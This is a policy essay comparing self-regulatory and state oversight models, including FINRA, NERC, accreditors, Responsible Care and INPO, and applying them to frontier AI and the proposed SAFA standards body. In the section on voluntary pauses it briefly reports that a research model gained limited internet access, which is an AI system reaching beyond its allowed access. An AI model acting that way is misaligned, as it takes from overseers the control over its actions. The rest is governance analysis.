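# Which AI safety oversight tasks can be handed to industry bodies and which need the state

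## What it means to delegate oversight, and who oversees frontier AI now

Oversight of frontier AI means setting safety rules for the companies that build the most capable general AI models, checking whether they follow the rules, and acting when they do not. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government can do this work through its own agency, or it can delegate, which means handing parts of the work to a private body, with or without an agency supervising that body.

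Delegation is common in American regulation. One private organization polices stockbrokers, and another writes the reliability rules for the electric grid. Private accreditors effectively decide which colleges may enroll students who pay with federal loans. Private accreditors also inspect most of the hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. In September 2026, reporters learned that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private safety body for AI, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would answer to no government agency.

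It is more useful to treat oversight as five tasks than as one, because the tasks call for different skills and different amounts of power. Arguments about delegating oversight often treat it as a single task that the state either keeps or gives away.

### The five tasks

Writing standards means specifying what a developer must do or achieve, such as which dangerous abilities it must test for before releasing a model or how well it must protect the model's files from theft. A single standard can contain both a decision about method, such as how to measure whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and a decision about the acceptable-risk level, the amount of danger to the public that the rule allows. Engineers can settle much about measurement among themselves, but the acceptable-risk level is not an engineering question, even where engineers end up setting it.

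Checking consists of testing models and auditing the companies that develop them. An audit examines a company's records, its security, and whether its claims are true. In a third-party audit, an outside organization does this with access to non-public information, unlike a reviewer who reads only what the company chose to publish.

Somebody also has to decide who is fit to audit. This is a form of accreditation, the formal recognition that an organization meets set requirements. People use the word both for approving providers, such as hospitals, and for approving those who inspect providers. For frontier AI, the open question is mostly about approving auditors.

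Incident reporting covers which events a developer must disclose after something goes wrong, to whom and how fast, and who else may read the report. Enforcement is the response to a breach of the rules. It requires coercive power, the legal ability to compel information from a firm without its consent, or to fine, suspend or stop it.

Governments already divide oversight tasks among public and private bodies. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional society, writes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission incorporates parts of that code into its regulations and enforces them against reactor operators. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration lets private laboratories test much of the electrical equipment used in American workplaces, but it decides which laboratories qualify. NASA runs a confidential system for the Federal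 Aviation Administration (FAA) where pilots can report their own mistakes, so that the people who read the reports are not the people who suspend licenses. If governments let the AI industry write the tests for its models, they would still have to decide who runs those tests, who approves the testers and who can halt a release.

### Four arrangements

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and applies rules for firms in that industry. An SRO without legal powers is a voluntary industry body, which firms may join, ignore or leave, and its harshest penalty is expulsion. A supervised SRO has legal powers and compulsory membership, and a government agency (its supervisor) can review its rules and penalties.

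Private certifiers and accreditors examine organizations and approve some of them. Their approval has force because the government attaches a legal consequence to it, usually access to money or to a market. In the remaining arrangement, officials at a state agency write the rules, inspect and punish, as the FAA does for airlines. Few agencies do all three alone, as the boiler code shows.

The supervised SRO that AI executives mention most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes it as an independent, industry-funded regulator to which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in effect delegates oversight. The authority originates with Congress, which in 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and discipline their own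 members. Later law made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it can bring its own case against a broker whether or not FINRA has acted. A broker whom a FINRA panel fines or bars can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court of appeals. So the private body does the daily work, but public officials can overrule it on both rules and penalties.

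In electricity, the Federal Power Act gives authority to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which delegates some of it to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC began as a voluntary council that utilities set up after a large blackout in 1965. Its standards had no legal force in the United States until after the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that let FERC certify one organization to write and enforce mandatory reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC the next year.

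FERC has less control over the text of the rules than the SEC does. It can approve a NERC standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to produce a standard on a given subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. The law also requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical judgment. FERC has more power over penalties. NERC and the regional bodies that do most of its inspecting must notify FERC of each penalty, and FERC can review it before it takes effect. FERC can also penalize a utility directly.

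Hospitals are not required to join an accrediting body. A hospital that wants Medicare payments must meet federal conditions, and it can show this in two ways. State inspectors can examine it on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, or it can obtain accreditation from a private organization that CMS has approved, most often the Joint Commission. CMS then "deems" the accredited hospital to comply. CMS compares each accreditor's standards with the federal conditions, approves the accreditor for no more than six years at a time, and sends state inspectors to re-examine some accredited hospitals. An accreditor can withdraw a hospital's accreditation, but only CMS can stop its Medicare payments.

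College accreditors have more independence from their supervisor, the Department of Education, which recognizes them for up to five years at a time on the advice of a standing committee. The law requires an accreditor's standards to cover certain subjects, including student achievement and curricula, but forbids the Department to prescribe the content of those standards. A college that loses its recognized accreditor loses access to federal student aid, which many colleges could not survive, so an accreditor can in effect close a college without having the legal power to do so.

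Money, seats and appeals are arranged as follows in the four systems.

| | FINRA | NERC | Hospital accreditors | College accreditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms, through fees | Electricity suppliers, and through them customers, under a budget that FERC approves | Hospitals, through fees | Colleges, through dues and fees |
| Who governs | A board on which public members outnumber industry members | Independent trustees whom member representatives elect | Private boards; hospital and medical associations founded the Joint Commission | Commissioners drawn largely from colleges, with some public members |
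| Who must take part | Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Users, owners and operators of the main US grid must obey the standards, though they need not be members | Nobody; state inspection is the alternative | Any college that wants federal student aid |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | FERC | CMS, by comparison with federal conditions | The accreditor; the Department reviews the accreditor as a whole |
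| Who hears appeals | FINRA's appeals council, then the SEC, then a federal court | NERC, then FERC, then a federal court | The accreditor, on accreditation; the federal health department, on loss of Medicare | The accreditor's appeals panel, then arbitration, then a federal court |

The industry pays in every column, so industry money alone does not show whether a body is supervised. The bodies differ in how often a public official can say no to them. An official can reject each FINRA rule and, if a broker appeals, each penalty, but may have the chance to reject a college accreditor only once in five years.

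### Who oversees frontier AI in the United States

Frontier AI has no federal chain of this kind. Congress has passed no statute that requires developers to submit models for approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for abilities that bear on national security, such as skill at cyberattacks. Developers give CAISI access by agreement, and it cannot demand a model or stop a release.

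CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, PBS News (2026, *AP sources*) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Critics of industry bodies worry about capture, in which an overseer's decisions come to favor the interests of those it oversees. A public tester faces political pressure, and a fair comparison sets SAFA against the office that exists, with its staffing and politics, rather than an ideal one.

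The main federal policy is an executive order of June 2, 2026, under which the government asks developers for up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order also aims to strengthen AI cybersecurity and prosecute cybercrime, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and although national security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

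The administration finalized its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the document in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At that point, outsiders could not tell what the review involved or whether the companies invited to undergo it had done so.

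Officials did use compulsion that same June, through export controls. Claims Journal reports that the controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the US government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The federal government can stop a frontier model, but it did so with a law made for foreign trade, which gives developers little of the notice, published rules and appeal that stockbrokers have under FINRA.

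On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Binding duties written for frontier developers come mainly from US states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains similar duties and puts an office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of them. Illinois's SB 315 also places obligations on frontier developers.

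Of the four arrangements, the Frontier Model Forum is a clear case of a voluntary industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions that can support industry standards. Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, written at the founding, sets out the terms. A company could join if it showed a strong commitment to safety in its frontier models and took part in joint projects. The founders planned to settle the charter, governance and funding through a working group and an executive board, to bring in other perspectives through an advisory board, and to consult civil society and government on the design. The public role went no further than consultation. No agency approves the Forum's recommendations, and developers can disregard them.

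### The plan for SAFA

SAFA grew out of an attempt to create a body with more government involvement. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body, modeled on FINRA, that would vet frontier models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called an "FAA for AI".

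The administration was working on a similar idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal, and in July the plan was before the White House chief of staff. Many details were missing, including how the regulator would be funded and what kind of assessments it would make. The SEC's role in overseeing AI companies was also unclear, given that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three policy specialists for the Council on Foreign Relations that month, said that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style body, and that its success would depend on design choices then being made.

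The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled. Two accounts give different reasons, which could both be true. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. If so, the companies' preference was not the only reason for the lack of a public supervisor.

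Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed a safety standards body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's name and outline. It would operate without government oversight, and the founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch was publicly known by early December.

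The known details of the plan come from unnamed people close to it, and they cover all five tasks, but unevenly. SAFA would write standards, partly by spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made. It would also support third-party testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and run a system for qualifying independent auditors. The details include almost nothing about enforcement, and Stan notes that the founders had not set out SAFA's powers.

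As of September, the working group had also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. According to 李, some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its evaluations, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. Membership rules were also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models (models whose files anyone can download), though their models could come under SAFA's standards once they passed a capability threshold. SAFA would define that threshold, so its founders would have a say in which of their competitors its standards apply to.

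The group had been discussing well-known people for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list, so it is better evidence of the standing the founders wanted than of who will run the body.

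Competitors and reformers objected early. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the dispute over guardrails is about "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*, allows self-regulatory organizations (SROs) a narrow role in governing AI but argues from financial history that they cannot replace public oversight. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

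Reports describe SAFA as modeled on FINRA, and it may well resemble FINRA in its funding and closeness to the industry, but its legal position would be different. A brokerage firm that quits FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, and one that stays can appeal a penalty to the SEC. Under the reported plan, a developer that quit SAFA could keep releasing models, and one that stayed could not appeal to a public body. Nor would any agency review SAFA's rules on the public's behalf. SAFA is therefore, for now, a voluntary industry body with more tasks than the Frontier Model Forum.

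## When industry bodies work without legal force

Developers would need a reason other than legal force to follow SAFA's rules. Advocates of self-regulation usually argue that people in an industry know more about its dangers than officials do, can change rules faster than a legislature can, and can pay for scarce experts. They also argue that each firm has a reason to keep the others careful, because the public blames the whole industry when one firm causes a disaster.

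Knowledge, speed and money affect whether an industry can oversee itself, but only the shared damage gives it a motive to do so. The argument therefore depends mostly on that damage.

### The premises and the objections to them

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, writes that much of what an overseer of frontier AI would need to know is proprietary or exists only in the heads of a company's staff. This includes how the company trained a model and ran its safety tests. Omarova (2011), in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, similarly writes that private financial firms may be best placed to spot trends in complex markets, and that they can follow their own risks across borders where a national regulator's jurisdiction ends. But an industry body gets this knowledge only if rival firms hand it over, and it may also have reasons to keep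 quiet about a danger it knows of.

Thomas points out that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and that legislatures and courts cannot keep up with changes of that size. Private bodies can keep up, but they can also loosen rules as quickly as they tighten them. Where members vote on the rules, those with the most to lose can delay changes.

One argument for industry bodies is that federal salary limits and hiring rules keep experts out of government, while an industry can pay market wages. But industry can also fund a government agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. These fees do not lift the federal salary limits, so the argument keeps some force in AI, where developers bid against each other for researchers. A drawback of relying on an industry body is that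 the firms paying for its experts can threaten to stop.

Omarova calls an industry whose firms expect to prosper or fail together a "community of fate", and quotes two earlier scholars, Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, who called nuclear power and chemicals the best examples. But each firm bears only part of a shared loss, which weakens its motive to prevent it. Suppose a precaution would cost one firm $10 million and save an industry of ten equal firms $40 million in lost public trust. The industry would gain $30 million overall, but the firm would pay $10 million and get back only $4 million, so it does better to skip the precaution and hope the other nine take theirs. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this free riding alongside two related problems. Firms with poor records may join a program to hide among better ones (adverse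 selection), and firms that have joined may relax because membership protects them (moral hazard).

Thomas is confident in industry expertise but proposes a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) rather than a voluntary body, because competition would otherwise weaken any promise developers made to each other.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

By the late 1980s, American chemical companies had a strong shared motive to regulate themselves. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls found that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, created a safety and environmental program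 called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes set out what functions a company had to carry out but not how far it had to cut its pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the program, though it had expelled none by the late 1990s.

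King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared pollution by members of Responsible Care with that of non-members. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Some 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

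Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and they tended to be larger and better known. After 1990 their scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8, but it was the opposite of what the program was meant to produce. In a comparison of the years before and after 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the program existed, while members' rose by less than 2. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, which a trade association could have presented as a success for its program if nobody had separated members from non-members.

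The study is better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, the slower improvement among members was no longer statistically significant. Their models explained little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The data also cover only routine emissions, and the program might have done better on accidents.

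King and Lenox argue that the program worked as a "smoke screen". Membership made careful and careless firms look alike, so outsiders could no longer tell which ones to press, and public attention may have moved to the firms that had not joined. They add that the companies shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing what people think as well as by cutting pollution.

The association later gave the program some of the force it had lacked. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the program. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing,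 called the shift to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". The shift at least suggests that the industry's leaders no longer believed gentle pressure would work.

### Voluntary grid rules and the 2003 blackout

NERC had much more detailed rules than the chemical association, and its members had a more direct interest in following them, since a failure on one utility's lines can spread to neighboring utilities within minutes. From 1968 it relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest of all those involved", according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Its members were ten regional councils, which funded NERC and adapted its standards to their regions.

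One basic rule required a grid operator to be able to lose its most important line or generator at any time without setting off a wider failure. After any loss, the operator had 30 minutes to get back to that position. On August 14, 2003, FirstEnergy, the utility for northern Ohio, lost three major transmission lines within an hour because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its operators did not understand what was happening because their monitoring tools had failed and they had no backup. They did not restore the system to a safe state within 30 minutes or properly warn neighboring systems. Soon after 4 p.m., the failure spread across eight states and Ontario. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

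NERC's investigators found seven violations of its standards. FirstEnergy committed four, and the others involved the regional coordinators that were supposed to watch over utilities. One coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was using out-of-date data to monitor the grid in real time. It also lacked clear authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the coordinator's operating agreement.

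Besides lacking enforcement power, NERC had no defined requirements for trimming trees, and some of its other standards were so vague that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices. NERC and the industry knew about several of the gaps and, according to the task force, "moved slowly" to close them. Audits were irregular, and a utility that failed one did not have to fix anything. The task force put much of the blame on NERC's members, who drafted and voted on the standards and decided how much auditing they would support. It noted that NERC had an independent board but "no structural independence from the industry it represents". The speed and expertise that advocates claim for private rule-making had not produced clear rules when the experts' employers preferred flexibility.

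The task force's leading recommendation was that governments make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. NERC itself and many in the industry supported this, and reports to the US government had raised similar doubts about voluntary compliance since 1998. With competition, utilities that had once run generation, transmission and local supply as a single regional monopoly were breaking up, and the new companies had less reason to do each other favors. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) adds that the investigators found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. The industry had seen these failures before and had not corrected them under voluntary rules, which weighed heavily with Congress when it passed the law on mandatory standards in 2005.

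The task force claimed only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted the start of this blackout".

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest case for a private body without legal powers. Utilities set it up in 1979, months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though no law required them to. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over 100 interviews. It describes nuclear safety practices before the accident as appalling and the change afterwards as a transformation, with INPO as a main cause. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could close all of them.

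INPO acts on that belief through peer ranking. It sends teams, which include experienced operators on loan from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. At a closed annual meeting, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities see every company's grades. An executive whose plant is near the bottom must face peers who know about the low grade and have their own money at risk.

Part of that risk is a legal liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear accidents, all reactor operators must contribute to the damages if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that it moved the industry to act once operators understood it after Three Mile Island. Devanney also notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance,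 so a utility in effect has to stay in INPO even though the law lets it leave.

Beyond the insurers, INPO can turn to the NRC, which can close a reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected and ordered a shutdown. They call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Rees. INPO rarely needed the NRC, but every executive at the annual meeting knew that INPO could call on it.

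There is good evidence of how INPO's pressure on operators worked, but only weak evidence of how much safer it made their plants. American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980, but the NRC also tightened its requirements in those years, after Three Mile Island. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages operators to be candid but prevents outsiders from checking the results. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the NRC had both missed the corrosion for years.

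The state's record in the same industry is not strong. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the NRC, counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified. If the NRC was slow to check improvements, frequent visits from experienced operators probably added scrutiny that the agency was not providing.

### Why a threat can work without being used

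Economic theory offers an explanation for the difference between INPO and Responsible Care. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modeled a self-regulatory organization that enforces rules against fraud and aims to make its members as well off as possible. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, explained the model step by step and gave it numerical values for a laboratory experiment.

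In the model, a broker invests a customer's money. The customer cannot see whether the investment did well, so the broker can falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. The SRO can investigate at a cost, which customers cover through a fee, and it announces in advance how often it will do so. Customers have different alternatives for their money and stay away if the terms are poor.

A customer can keep a broker honest with a penalty for lying or a bonus for reporting a good result. The penalty is cheaper for the customer, but it works only if somebody investigates. Suppose a good investment returns 200 and a bad one 20, and a broker caught lying gives up the hidden 180. If the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32 percent of bad reports, a liar can expect to keep 68 percent of 180, or about 122, so the customer must offer a bonus of at least that much to make honesty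 pay. If the SRO investigates 67 percent, a bonus of about 59 is enough. The full model includes fines and brokers who dislike risk, which changes the amounts, but less investigation still means larger bonuses. Lax enforcement therefore raises the income of every broker, including the honest ones. The SRO keeps some enforcement only because too many customers would leave without it.

The next case adds a government that wants customers to do well. It sees how often the SRO investigates and can then add investigations of its own. Because the government knows less than the SRO, each investigation costs it more. In Van Koten and Ortmann's main example, an investigation costs the government 40 and the SRO 10. The table gives the payoffs in the experiment's units.

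| Share of bad reports the SRO investigates | Payoffs if the government cannot act | Government's best response | Payoffs after that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Members 10, customers 1 | Investigate 67% | Members 8, customers 6 |
| 32% | Members 17, customers 7 | Investigate a further 32% | Members 10, customers 9 |
| 67% | Members 11, customers 13 | Do nothing | Members 11, customers 13 |

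If the government cannot act, the SRO investigates 32 percent of cases, because that rate gives its members a payoff of 17. Once the government can act, that rate would bring in expensive public investigators and cut members' payoff to 10. The SRO therefore investigates 67 percent itself, which gives members 11. The government then has nothing useful to add and never opens a case, and customers' payoff rises from 7 to 13.

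The example also compares delegation with direct regulation. When the SRO does nothing and an expensive government does all the work, customers get 6, slightly less than the 7 they get from a lax SRO that nobody watches. The ranking reversed when Van Koten and Ortmann raised the chance of a good investment from 25 to 50 percent, with customers getting 37 from the government alone and 23 from the unwatched SRO. In both versions, customers did best when the SRO investigated heavily and the government had no need to.

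The level of enforcement that the SRO has to reach depends on the government's own ability to enforce. In the example with a 25 percent chance of success, raising the government's cost per investigation from 40 to 55 lowered the rate it would choose on its own from 67 to 54 percent, so the SRO had to match only the lower figure.

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the two roles over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, between 50 and 60 percent of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choices. The players could see the payoffs, so the experiment shows that many people learn to head off a clear threat, but it cannot show whether real industry bodies care only about their members' profits or whether a real government would carry out its threat.

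The theory has two further limits when applied to safety. In the model, self-regulation protects customers, who can walk away from a bad deal, but the victims of a chemical leak or a misused AI model may never have dealt with the company. An SRO without oversight would have even less reason to protect them than to protect customers. Also, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that an SRO's investigations can displace the penalty of a bad reputation, which benefits members and harms their customers. King and Lenox's smoke screen is a similar effect in a real industry.

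### Frontier AI against the conditions

The model and the three industries suggest that a voluntary body works when firms share a reputation, someone can see how each firm behaves, firms have much to lose by leaving, and the state can credibly step in. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but their association relied on self-assessment and expelled nobody. Utilities depended on each other physically, but a utility could fail an audit without consequence. Nuclear operators met all four conditions, although only INPO and the operators could see the grades. They were also few, and regulation shielded them from much of the competition other firms face, so INPO's success may be partly due to conditions that the design of a new body cannot reproduce.

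**Shared reputation.** AI developers only partly share a reputation. Nash, a scholar of industry codes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe, and distrust of AI could have the same effect. A disaster at one developer could bring strict rules for all. But the leading developers are well known and compete partly on their reputations for safety, so a rival's scandal can bring them customers. The Price-Anderson Act makes US reactor operators help pay for each other's accidents, but no law does this for AI developers.

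Developers' explanations for weakening their promises show how competition works against the common interest. Anthropic had pledged to hold back models it could not make safe enough, but dropped the guarantee in 2026. In a statement that Thomas quotes, the company explained that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI had responded to the same pressure by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

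OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed development in autumn 2026, though no law required it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of the year both companies had endorsed a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time.

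The pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage that its competitors do not share. But both were short, and each company set its own terms and could have resumed at any time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An industry body would need developers to stop when someone else judged it necessary, and neither pause tested whether they would.

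**Visible conduct.** Outsiders can test a released model, but they see much less of how a company trains its models or uses them internally. The best-known independent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

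The grades need some caution because the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, its reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and companies could earn credit for answering its questionnaire. The more factual findings are harder to dismiss. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was among the companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and the reviewers found that it still had none. Several existing frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because federal law required every large factory, member or not, to report its emissions in pounds. AI has no equivalent record, so a similar study of a voluntary AI body would be very hard.

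**Strong reasons to stay.** A developer that left the Frontier Model Forum would lose little beyond its seat. Thomas notes that xAI is the only major American developer outside the forum, and it has still been able to raise money and release models. A second industry body would make leaving even easier. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy*, a model of stock exchanges that police their own brokers, finds that competition between exchanges can cause a race to the bottom in enforcement when investors cannot judge how well each exchange monitors its brokers. Developers would have more to lose by leaving if insurers, cloud providers or large customers insisted on membership, as nuclear insurers in effect do.

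**A credible state threat.** In the DeMarzo model, a self-regulatory organization raises its standards because it can predict what the government would do. The export controls that stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 came within days of its release and gave developers little idea how careful they had to be to avoid government intervention. US state and European laws come closer to the predictable threat in the model. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This fits the theory, though the companies may have had other reasons.

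The threat also depends on whether officials could do the work themselves. INPO's members knew that the NRC had inspectors who could enter a plant and judge what they saw. CAISI has no such right of entry, and some of SAFA's planners saw CAISI's limited resources as a reason for a private body to do more. Under the model, those limited resources are also a reason to expect less of that body, because developers need only match the enforcement they believe the government could manage on its own.

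## Writing standards

A safety standard for frontier models must specify how to measure a danger, which safeguards developers need, how much risk is acceptable, and which firms must comply. Committees tend to decide all four with a single vote on a single text. A body that people trust to design good tests can therefore end up deciding how much risk the public bears.

### Which decisions are technical

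Measurement is the most technical of the four. Researchers can check whether a test gives the same result when repeated and whether it predicts what a model does outside the laboratory, though many of the people best placed to do this are employed by developers. Safeguards are partly technical. Engineers can find out which ones work and what they cost, but they can't determine from their expertise how much a developer should have to spend to protect other people.

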